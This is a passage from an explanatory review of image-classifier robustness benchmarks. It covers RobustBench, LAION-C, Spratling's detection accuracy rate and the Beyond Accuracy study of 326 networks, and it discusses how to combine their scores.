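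AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It reduced one network's accuracy under attack from a published 52.4% to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's gradient-free attack caused most of the last part of this drop, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. When they repeated that attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. RobustBench now flags a network if the gradient-free attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other attacks have finished.

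Test conditions haven't always been identical either. An older copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has entries up to November 2020. Its footnotes mark six CIFAR-10 results from tests that allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.031 instead of 8/255, or about 0.0314. The difference is only about 1%, but it makes the test slightly easier, and a reader would not know about it without the footnotes.

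Each RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks on one kind of input. One covers attacks that may change every pixel a little, another covers attacks whose total change is limited, and a third covers common corruptions. First place on one leaderboard is a poor predictor of a network's rank on the others, as the fog results show.

*VanillaBench* (2026) also criticises RobustBench for providing no ordinary networks as a baseline. The CIFAR-10 list does include one, in last place, with 94.8% standard accuracy and 0% under attack. But measuring how much accuracy a much larger network lost through adversarial training requires an ordinary version of that same network. *VanillaBench* adds such baselines and finds that recent robust networks have come closer to ordinary accuracy, though the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

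### Test images that are no longer unfamiliar

Training data can affect robustness as much as the training method does. In one paper on the RobustBench list, the same network design reached 57.1% accuracy under attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.9% with extra data. Croce and colleagues therefore mark entries that used extra data, so that readers can compare models trained on similar data.

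ImageNet-C results are especially hard to compare when some of the networks were trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. ImageNet-C was a test of unfamiliar conditions for networks trained only on the clean ImageNet photographs. The web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a network trained on it may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar images.

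In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in LAION, the captioned web collection on which many CLIP models train. They searched it for the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar faults. They also used features from a CLIP network to measure how far ImageNet-C is from LAION, and built a new test set, LAION-C, that is further away (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C).

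LAION-C uses six distortions chosen to be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles |
| Glitched | Strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace the image but keep its colours |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it |
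| Stickers | Patches from other images cover parts of it |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker |

Each distortion has five strengths, from almost harmless to so strong that either people or a standard vision transformer does no better than chance. Li, Klein and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, to make the test manageable for human participants. With 273 photographs per broad class, there are about 131,000 distorted images.

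They tested 58 models. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% and fell little as the corruption got stronger, while on LAION-C it fell steeply and varied more between models. They interpret this as further evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to the models. But a test can be harder without being less familiar, and distortions this drastic would probably look unlike the images in any collection of photographs. These comparisons make it likely that ImageNet-C is partly familiar to web-trained networks, but they don't show how many points of accuracy that familiarity adds.

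Training a network on a test's distortions can greatly raise its score. To check that LAION-C's distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects, Li, Klein and colleagues gave a large CLIP-based network extra training on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Averaged over the six distortions, it rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. A network can gain these roughly 30 points without becoming better at handling new distortions.

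The evidence about familiarity is more direct for changes of style. Li, Klein and colleagues cite two papers by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023 and 2024), which found that test sets of this kind overlap with LAION-400M, part of the LAION data. The second is *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the source of the experiment with CLIP models trained only on natural photographs. Removing the similar images and retraining, as in that experiment, is the best way to find out how much they matter, but it's expensive, and outsiders can't do it if a company keeps its training data private.

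LAION-C also includes a comparison with people. Nineteen students saw distorted images for 2.5 seconds each, then had another two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The best model did far better than the best participant on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. The two were about level on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Earlier studies had found people well ahead of models on distorted images.

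This comparison somewhat favours the models, because it compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, who had only a few seconds for each image. The models also seem to work differently from people. Li, Klein and colleagues measured whether people and models made mistakes on the same images, and found values from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They suspect that the models sometimes use the background, so a high score on LAION-C doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises the object.

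LAION-C's distortions had to be artificial to be unfamiliar, which makes the benchmark less useful for predicting performance in a particular setting. An outdoor camera will encounter fog and rain but not mosaics. ImageNet-C may still be a good test of how a web-trained network handles fog, even if it no longer tests how the network handles unfamiliar distortions.

### Differences that could be chance

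Even when two papers use the same test, one score may be higher only because of which images happened to be in the test. A network that labels 500 of 1,000 images correctly has an accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 points, on either side of the score. With 10,000 images, it extends about one point on either side.

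Many gaps on leaderboards are smaller than the margin of error that comes from testing on a limited number of images. In a RobustBench list with entries up to 2024, the entries ranked 42nd to 51st all had accuracies under attack between 56.8% and 57.6% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for ImageNet because the attacks take so long. One network scored 27.6% on those images, give or take 2.8 points. Its published figure of 33.4% is outside that interval, so chance in the choice of images doesn't easily explain the drop.

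The RobustBench project page has an extreme example, though it is only meant to demonstrate the software. Croce and colleagues run two of the four attacks on the Carmon2019 network with 50 images and get an accuracy of 52%. The official figure, from all four attacks on the whole test set, is 59.5%. Adding attacks can't raise the accuracy on the same images, so the 50 images must have been harder than average for this network. With so few images, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

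A paired comparison can detect smaller differences, as it did with few-shot episodes. Suppose networks A and B each label the same 1,000 images:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 470 | 50 |
| A wrong | 20 | 460 |

A has an accuracy of 52% and B of 49%. If these were results from two separate samples, the interval for the difference of three points would be about 4.4 points either way, so B might well be better. But the networks agree on whether 930 of the images are easy enough to get right, and those images say nothing about which network is better. Write b for the images that only A gets right, c for those that only B gets right, and n for the total. The standard error of the difference is then

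√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 0.83 points here. The 95% interval is 1.6 points either way, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

This calculation depends on how often the networks disagree, which a reader can't work out from two published accuracies. It requires the results for each image, or the networks themselves, many of which RobustBench offers for download. Neither interval accounts for chance in training. For example, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by about ten points on pixelated images. To claim that one training method is better than another, researchers have to train several networks with each. DomainBed also repeats the search for settings.

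### What to report, and what a common test can't fix

To make a result comparable, researchers have to report the exact test images and any processing, the metric, the type and size of the changes they allowed, the network design, and all the training data, including any used for pretraining. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They also want a clear warning on any result whose settings were chosen using the test domain. The number of settings tried matters too, as much for the older methods as for the new one. Publishing the trained networks and their predictions for each image lets others run stronger attacks and paired comparisons later.

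A shared benchmark solves much of this problem, but researchers can then tailor their methods to that benchmark. According to Li, Klein and colleagues, earlier research found that some ways of altering training images improved ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. In 2022 RobustBench added a second set, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene geometry to produce more realistic corruptions, partly to check whether networks had become too specialised. RobustBench still ranked entries by their ImageNet-C scores, so researchers who wanted a high rank still had an incentive to optimise for ImageNet-C.

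Attacks can also become specialised. Before RobustBench, researchers often tested new attacks on the same two well-known networks for each dataset. On one of those networks, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and such a small lead might not carry over to other networks. Croce and colleagues also worry that developers will design defences around AutoAttack, so they invite attacks tailored to individual networks.

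Years of competition on one test set don't always distort the ranking of models. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the order of the models hardly changed. But the new photographs were collected in much the same way as the old ones, whereas a network that resists AutoAttack may be attacked with a different method. Finding out whether it resists other attacks requires continually adding new tests, and each new test makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

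A shared test can also be the wrong one for a particular use. Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee real-world safety, because small pixel changes and artificial corruptions may not represent all realistic threats. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz have similar doubts about some of the datasets in DomainBed, noting that someone who needed to classify cartoons would probably collect and label a few.

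## What do benchmarks that test many properties at once find?

Each RobustBench leaderboard covers one kind of input, so it can't show whether a network that resists attacks also rejects images of objects it wasn't trained to recognize, such as calculators. Finding out requires running several kinds of test on the same trained network. Spratling's benchmark tests each network on five kinds of image and combines the results into a single score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures nine properties of 326 networks, each on its own scale. The two studies cover different properties, and their results differ on how often improving one property worsens another.

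### One threshold and four outcomes

Spratling took most of his scoring rule from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. Ordinary tests of unknown-class detection penalise a system for rejecting a radio that it would have called a phone, because a radio is a known object. Zhu and colleagues instead count a rejection as right whenever the label would have been wrong. Every image then has one of four outcomes:

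| | System accepts the image | System rejects the image |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Success | Error |
| The label is wrong, or the object is unknown | Error | Success |

Their detection error rate, or DER, is the share of images that end in an error. Spratling reports the share that end in success, the detection accuracy rate:

DAR = (right labels accepted + wrong labels rejected) / all images.

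Suppose the phone and radio classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the threshold accepts 902 of those and rejects 30 of the 50 mislabeled ones. The DAR is then (902 + 30)/1,000, or 93.2%. Any label for a calculator is wrong, so if the threshold rejects 150 of 200 calculators, the DAR on them is 75%.

This change in what counts as success can determine which detection method looks best. Zhu and colleagues compared softmax confidence with GradNorm on a ResNet-50 and four sets of unknown images. The false positive rate of softmax confidence was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when the system was supposed to accept every ImageNet validation image, but 16.6% better when it was supposed to accept only the images the network had labelled correctly. Softmax confidence is often low on mislabelled images, and the usual test counts rejecting them as a mistake.

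They then tested nine confidence scores on several kinds of network, using four sets of unknown images and four sets of ImageNet objects, some corrupted or drawn. No score consistently beat softmax confidence by a significant margin, much as Jaeger and colleagues found with AURC. But small differences between scores depended on the threshold. On the VGG-19 network, softmax confidence had a DER of 31.8% and ReAct 33.7% when the threshold was set to accept 99% of the correctly labelled training images. At 95%, ReAct was slightly better, with 21.2% against 21.8%. The network could matter far more. ViM, a score that uses both a network's features and its raw outputs, was the best of the nine on the transformer Swin-B, but on VGG-19 its DER at the 99% threshold was 68.3%.

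Spratling uses softmax confidence and applies the same 95% threshold, set on correctly labelled clean images, to every kind of test image. He also tests attacked and unrecognisable images, which Zhu and colleagues didn't, and most of the networks he tried did worst on one of these two types.

### Five ways of training the same network

To check that the benchmark could distinguish different strengths, Spratling trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in five ways, three times each. The baseline used only random crops and mirror images. The second method added random noise of varying strength, and the third was standard adversarial training. The fourth, PixMix, repeatedly mixed altered training images with one another or with pictures of fractals. The fifth, RegMixup, trained on both ordinary images and blends of two images.

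The corrupted images had every type of corruption at every severity. AutoAttack produced the attacked images, once with a limit on the change to each pixel and once with a limit on the total change. For novel classes, the benchmark used textures, house numbers and CIFAR-100 objects. The unrecognisable images were random blobs, pure noise, and test photographs scrambled in two ways. The DARs were:

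| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Novel class | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 84.9% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% |
| RegMixup | 93.3% | 82.2% | 14.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% |

Adversarial training gave by far the best result on attacked images and by far the worst on unrecognisable ones, such as random patterns. The adversarially trained network accepted almost seven in eight of the unrecognisable images, whereas the baseline rejected most of them. PixMix had almost the opposite results, doing well on unrecognisable images but poorly against AutoAttack.

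Both patterns also appeared on CIFAR-100, where the adversarially trained network scored 4.3% on unrecognisable images and PixMix scored 95.7%. When the unrecognisable images were pure noise, the adversarially trained network had an AUROC of 16%, which means that if a noise image and a real photograph were paired at random, it was more confident about the noise in about five of every six pairs. RegMixup raised the score on unrecognisable images from 62.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 49.8% to 29.0% on CIFAR-100.

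The scores in the attacked column don't measure correct labelling alone, because DAR also gives credit for rejections. RegMixup labelled none of the attacked images correctly, so its 14.8% consists entirely of images it rejected but would have mislabelled. An attacker who also tried to make the model confident in its wrong labels might reduce this score to nearly zero.

The same credit makes DAR higher than the share of images that get a right label. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 57.5% and a DAR of 66.9%. Since the threshold lets through 95% of the right labels, the full breakdown for 100 images is roughly:

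| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | 55 |
| Wrong label, rejected | 12 |
| Right label, rejected | 3 |
| Wrong label, accepted | 30 |

Catching 12 mistakes is useful if a person can look at the rejected images. If nobody can, the DAR of 67% is misleading, because the user gets a right answer for only 55 images.

All five methods used the same training schedule, which earlier researchers had recommended for adversarial training, so it may not suit the other four. Better tuning could change the small differences in the clean column, but it probably wouldn't close the gap of more than 85 points between PixMix and adversarial training on unrecognisable images. The noise-trained network's good score on corrupted images is less impressive than it looks because several of the test corruptions are kinds of noise.

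### Why detection looks worse by DAR than by AUROC

By the usual measure, most of these networks seem good at recognising unrecognisable images. The next table averages the AUROC over the four kinds and gives the DAR at both thresholds that Spratling tried:

| Training | AUROC | DAR, 95% threshold | DAR, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.7% | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Random noise | 88.6% | 56.3% | 37.7% |
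| Adversarial | 72.8% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| PixMix | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| RegMixup | 97.2% | 90.0% | 67.6% |

A classifier can have a high AUROC and a low DAR. Suppose it labels 20 photographs of phones correctly, 18 of them with confidence 0.99, one with 0.70 and one with 0.40. It is also tested on ten photographs of calculators, and its confidence is 0.80 on eight of them and 0.50 on the other two. The phone has the higher confidence in 182 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 91%. To compute the DAR, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 phones, so it can be at most 0.70. At 0.70, eight calculators are accepted too and only two are rejected, so the DAR on calculators is 20%. The AUROC is high because 18 phones rank above every calculator, but the DAR is low because a threshold that accepts the phone at 0.70 also accepts most of the calculators.

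Spratling concludes that current measures "grossly over-estimate likely real-world performance". Part of the gap between AUROC and DAR comes from their different scales. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50%, but it would reject only 5% of unknown images at a threshold that accepts 95% of all images. An AUROC of 72.8% and a DAR of 13.3% are therefore both somewhat better than guessing. Spratling's objection is stronger against readers who take an AUROC of 93% to mean that the system will catch 93% of unknown objects. At the 95% threshold, the baseline caught 63% of the unrecognisable images.

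The choice of threshold has a large effect. Moving from 95% to 99% raised the baseline's DAR on clean images by only 1.5 points, from 93.2% to 94.7%, but lowered it by about 36 points on both novel and unrecognisable images. Spratling found that the two thresholds gave similar rankings of the training methods. That holds overall, but on unrecognisable images the baseline scored higher than noise training at 95% and lower at 99%.

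He repeated the tests with three other confidence scores. When he used the highest raw score instead of softmax confidence, the baseline's DAR rose to 81.4% on novel classes and 77.7% on unrecognisable images. The adversarially trained network still rejected only about 15% of unrecognisable images, so the use of softmax alone doesn't explain its weakness.

### The leading RobustBench networks

The benchmark appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2025, and Spratling included tests of 16 networks that ranked near the top of RobustBench in November 2024. He favoured the highest-ranked ones but also picked some for variety, so they aren't a representative sample. Six of the DAR profiles show the range:

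| Network | Trained to resist | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Novel class | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-18-2 | Corruptions | 94.2% | 86.6% | 40.8% | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Attacks limited in total size | 93.5% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | Attacks limited per pixel | 92.0% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 59.3% | 21.2% |
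| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | Attacks limited per pixel | 80.4% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 42.9% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | Attacks limited per pixel | 76.0% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 34.2% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Attacks limited per pixel | 79.8% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 99.0% |

The CIFAR-100 WideResNet was RobustBench's best network on that dataset against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, yet it accepted 94% of the unrecognisable images. Compared with the small ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, it scored about 13 points higher on clean images and 15 points higher on attacked ones, but less than two points higher on unrecognisable ones. Spratling suggests that much of the effort on adversarial robustness may have been wasted, since an attacker can use random patterns instead.

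That seems too harsh. Classifying a picture of static as a phone and classifying an altered photograph of a phone as a radio are different failures, and in many systems only one of them would do harm. A developer could also put a separate detector in front of the robust network, a combination that Spratling proposes testing. But his results show that a high rank on RobustBench is not evidence that a network can do without the detector.

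The ImageNet results are also evidence that adversarial training doesn't inevitably cause the weakness. Both adversarially trained ImageNet networks he tested, ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L, rejected more than 95% of the unrecognisable images. They have newer designs than the WideResNets and were trained on larger and more varied images, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Design is a plausible part of the explanation, because XCiT-L12, also a transformer, did much better than the two WideResNets on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained against attacks limited in total size also did better than those trained against attacks limited per pixel.

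On ImageNet, the four networks' shared weakness was novel classes, where their DARs were between 38% and 47%. The test set includes ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to be hard to reject, so ordinary unknown objects might be easier to reject. Spratling used only 1,000 attacked images for these networks because AutoAttack is slow on them. Swin-L's lead of 0.8 points over ConvNeXt-L on attacked images could therefore be due to chance.

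### Nine measures for 326 networks

Hesse and colleagues collected existing tests and ran them on 326 publicly available networks, whereas Spratling applied one score to many kinds of image. They chose tests that can be run on any network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, without training it further.

| Property | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of clean ImageNet images labelled correctly |
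| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two attacks, FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy |
| Domain robustness | Accuracy on renditions, sketches, stylised images, edges and silhouettes, divided by clean accuracy |
| Calibration error | ECE combined with a version that uses adaptive bins for each class |
| Class balance | 1 minus the spread of accuracy across classes, combined with the same figure for average confidence |
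| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when a background from a random class replaces one from the right class |
| Shape bias | Share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture disagree |
| Cost | Number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network |

The shape test uses altered pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network answers "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 10 times, its shape bias is 30/90, or 0.33. Hesse and colleagues treat a higher value as better, partly because people rely mostly on shape, but they acknowledge that it isn't always better because some tasks depend on texture.

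The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the computing resources a network needs, but across the 326 networks it had a rank correlation above 0.85 with both memory use and the number of calculations.

Dividing by clean accuracy is meant to separate robustness from overall accuracy. But a network can score better just by doing worse on clean images, as it can with relative mCE and effective robustness.

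### What different kinds of training change

To measure the effect of a training method, Hesse and colleagues compared groups of networks with similar designs and averaged each group's scores. Four of their comparisons are below, with the ordinary networks' average to the left of each arrow. Higher is better for every measure except calibration error.

| Property | Larger training set (16 transformers) | Adversarial training (11 networks) | Self-supervised start (25 networks) | Vision-language (24 networks) |
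|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Domain robustness | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Calibration error | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
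| Class balance | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| Object focus | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

**Larger training sets.** Training on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet, improved transformers on every property measured except resistance to attacks. In a separate comparison of 14 convolutional networks (the older type of design that includes ResNet), it nearly halved calibration error but left domain robustness unchanged at 0.60.

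Adversarial training made networks more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images, which agrees with Spratling's results. Hesse and colleagues also list better domain robustness among the benefits, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 wasn't significant even at their most lenient level, p < 0.2. Multiplying these scores by clean accuracy gives the share of changed images labelled correctly, which was about 49% for the ordinary networks and about 47% for the adversarially trained ones. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on video frames.

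In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns features from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. When developers then trained the whole network on ImageNet labels, it did better than ordinary networks on most measures. When they trained only the last layer, average accuracy was six points lower than with ordinary training, and most other scores were lower too.

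Self-supervised networks often learn from more images, so the table can't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data. One pair of networks allows a cleaner comparison, because both use the ViT-B/16 design and trained only on ImageNet. The self-supervised one, MAE, had higher accuracy (0.84 against 0.81) and corruption robustness (0.71 against 0.66), but its domain robustness was only slightly higher (0.58 against 0.56). A single pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that pretraining itself can improve accuracy and corruption robustness, while much of the average gain in domain robustness comes from extra data.

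The gain in adversarial robustness from self-supervised pretraining is also doubtful. Hesse and colleagues measured it with FGSM and PGD because most networks got almost no answers right under AutoAttack, which left little to compare. When they ran AutoAttack as a check, the self-supervised and ordinary networks both scored 0.07. Most of the apparent gain from A1, a 600-pass training recipe, also disappeared under AutoAttack. A1 raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 with the simpler attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 with AutoAttack.

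Most of the vision-language models, which include CLIP, were not trained on ImageNet labels. Their domain robustness of 1.00 means they did about as well on sketches and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs. Their lower accuracy on clean images explains only a little of this. Of the 15 networks with the highest raw accuracy on the changed images, 14 were vision-language models.

Hesse and colleagues think the language part contributes, because the best vision-language model scored 0.87 on those images, while the best other network trained on a similarly large collection scored 0.79. But collections of similar size can have very different contents. When other researchers removed sketches and renditions from CLIP's training data, most of its advantage on such images disappeared, so the contents of the training data are the more likely explanation.

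The way class balance is measured may also partly explain why vision-language models score highly on it. Half of the score depends on how evenly a network's average confidence is spread across the classes. A network with an average confidence of 2% in every class would get a perfect result for that half, even if it recognised some classes much better than others. If its accuracy had a spread of 0.19 across classes, its combined score would still be √(0.81 × 1), or 0.90. The vision-language models have more than seven times the calibration error of the ordinary networks, so their confidence is unusual in some way. Per-class accuracy shows more directly whether a network neglects some classes.

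### Do the properties improve together?

Hesse and colleagues found that most of the desirable properties rise together across all 326 networks. More accurate networks tended to have better domain robustness, object focus and shape bias, and more parameters. Accuracy correlated strongly with class balance, partly because the accuracies of individual classes have less room to differ as overall accuracy approaches 100%. Object focus correlated strongly with every other property except calibration error. A network that relies less on backgrounds may be more robust in several ways, but these correlations can't show that improving object focus would cause the other gains.

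Calibration was much less closely related to the other properties. The study reports that accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, but it lists only domain robustness, class balance and shape bias as significantly related to calibration error, so the link with accuracy is uncertain.

Adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with corruption or domain robustness in the full collection, but the relation depends on which networks are included. Convolutional networks that resisted attacks better tended to do worse on corrupted images and changed domains, while transformers that resisted attacks better tended to do better. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported a positive relation, and Hesse and colleagues also found one when they repeated the calculation on a similar selection of networks, with correlations of 0.65 for corruptions and 0.69 for changed domains.

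Accuracy and adversarial robustness were positively correlated across the 326 networks, but adversarial training lowered accuracy by eight points on average. These findings are compatible if newer and larger networks are both more accurate and more robust. A developer can benefit from the correlation when choosing a ready-made network. But even a reliable correlation between networks may not predict what happens when the training of one network changes, and a developer about to start adversarial training should expect accuracy to fall.

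Spratling found trade-offs everywhere, while Hesse and colleagues report only a few. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study compared and tested. Spratling's ResNet-18 comparison held the network fixed and changed the training, which exposes conflicts between training methods. Hesse and colleagues calculated correlations across networks that differ in design, size, data and age. Adversarial training did the most damage in Spratling's tests on unrecognisable images, which Hesse and colleagues left out. The two studies agree where they overlap, on how adversarial training affects clean accuracy and resistance to attacks.

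### What the benchmarks cover

Neither benchmark includes all the properties in the other:

| Test | Zhu and colleagues | Spratling | Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New photographs or changes of style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks | No | AutoAttack | FGSM and PGD |
| Novel classes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrecognisable images | No | Yes | No |
| Calibration and class balance | No | No | Yes |
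| Few or mislabelled training examples | No | No | No |

Hesse and colleagues left out the detection of unknown objects because the result depends on the detection method, and the best method varies between networks. ViM's results on VGG-19 and Swin-B show that this is a real difficulty, but softmax confidence works with any of their networks, and using it for all of them would have given a fair minimum. Without such a test, a developer can't use the study to find which of the 326 networks is most likely to reject an unknown object, such as a calculator. Spratling's benchmark includes this kind of test, but it has no drawings or unaltered photographs from new sources, although he suggests adding both.

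Hesse and colleagues tested only networks that classify ImageNet images, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or tasks. Their vision-language models pick one of 1,000 class names, so the results don't cover systems that answer questions about an image in free-form text. They mention a 2023 study by Tu, Deng and Gedeon that compared a slightly different set of properties, but only for CLIP models. It found that CLIP's calibration can get worse when it is trained on a different dataset, so vision-language models may not all share one robustness profile.

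The last row of the coverage table is empty because both studies evaluate networks that are already trained. Tests of learning require retraining the networks, which Hesse and colleagues deliberately avoided.

In an earlier project, *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) did include learning from few examples. They defined a reliable model as one that handles uncertainty, copes with changed data and adapts to new tasks, and they assembled ten types of task from 40 datasets of images and text. The uncertainty tasks included rejecting doubtful inputs and recognising unknown classes. The adaptation tasks included learning from a few labelled examples and active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. They also built two large pretrained models, one for images and one for text, and reported that these improved on earlier results across the tasks. Since they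 designed both the tasks and the models, independent tests would be stronger evidence for the models. But *Plex* shows that a single project can test few-shot learning alongside the detection of unknown objects, although some of the tests require retraining.

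## Should the separate scores be combined into one number?

A developer who has tested a classifier on clean, corrupted, attacked, novel-class and unrecognisable images has five scores but must make one decision about whether to install it. Spratling publishes separate results and then combines them into a single figure, as do Hesse and colleagues. Combining scores requires deciding how much each property matters, and different decisions can put a different classifier first.

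### The case for one number

Spratling argues that a long list of results makes classifiers hard to compare, especially when methods that do well on one kind of image do badly on another. He measures DAR on every kind of image, so he can average the results. Averaging a mixture of accuracies and AUROCs would make no sense. He uses the average to find promising methods and the separate results to find their remaining weaknesses.

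A single number also helps to track progress. If next year's networks score higher on attacked images but lower on novel classes, a formula fixed in advance determines whether that counts as an improvement. It also stops researchers from emphasising whichever of their five scores looks best.

Even a plain average requires a decision about what to count. Spratling averages over the five types of image, not over collections or single images. Otherwise, adding more collections of unknown objects to the benchmark would shift the average in favour of methods that reject well. The number of types also affects the result. His benchmark treats novel-class and unrecognisable images as separate types, although both test rejection. If they counted as one type, adversarial training would rise from last of his five CIFAR-10 methods to third.

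### Five methods and three winners

The next table combines the DARs of those five methods in several ways. Spratling reports the two arithmetic means. The geometric mean and the minimum are calculated from his figures.

| Training | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean (calculated) | Minimum (calculated) | Arithmetic mean, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0 | 41.7 | 3.6 | 48.1 |
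| Random noise | 62.4 | 58.0 | **29.6** | 50.9 |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 48.1 |
| PixMix | **74.3** | 52.2 | 5.6 | **71.2** |
| RegMixup | 69.9 | **58.9** | 14.8 | 56.3 |

PixMix has the highest arithmetic mean because its near-perfect score on unrecognisable images makes up for its failure on attacked ones. A reader who sees only the average of 74.3% can't distinguish PixMix, which gets more than 94% of the attacked images wrong, from a network that scores 74.3% on all five types.

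The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. Doubling any one score has the same effect, so raising one from 5% to 10% helps as much as raising another from 45% to 90%, and a single score near zero pulls the mean down sharply. RegMixup has the highest geometric mean, but only by 0.9 points. At the 99% threshold, its score on attacked images drops from 14.8% to 1.9%, and its geometric mean falls to 32.1, behind noise training at 42.1 and PixMix at 41.8.

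Judging the methods by their lowest score favours noise training. Using the lowest score makes sense if an opponent can choose which kind of image to send, because the opponent will choose the kind the classifier handles worst. But it ignores the other four scores, so a classifier that scored 30% on everything, including clean photographs, would beat all five methods.

The threshold can change the order too. With the arithmetic mean, the baseline is slightly ahead of noise training at 95% acceptance (62.98 against 62.40) but behind it at 99% (48.06 against 50.91). The order at 95% is only weakly supported, because the gap is small and each figure comes from only three training runs. PixMix leads by a wide margin at both thresholds.

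Its lead is less secure if the weights change. In the plain average, each type counts for 20%. If attacked images counted for 36% and the other types shared the rest equally, adversarial training would go from last place to first. Neither set of weights is neutral. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe averaging as an unspoken utilitarian principle, since an equal gain on one test can make up for any loss on another.

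### The QUBA score

Averaging is harder for Hesse and colleagues, whose nine properties have different units. Calibration errors are around 0.005, while the number of parameters runs into the hundreds of millions. Their QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) first expresses each result as a distance from an average network:

QUBA = [1 / Σ wᵢ] · Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

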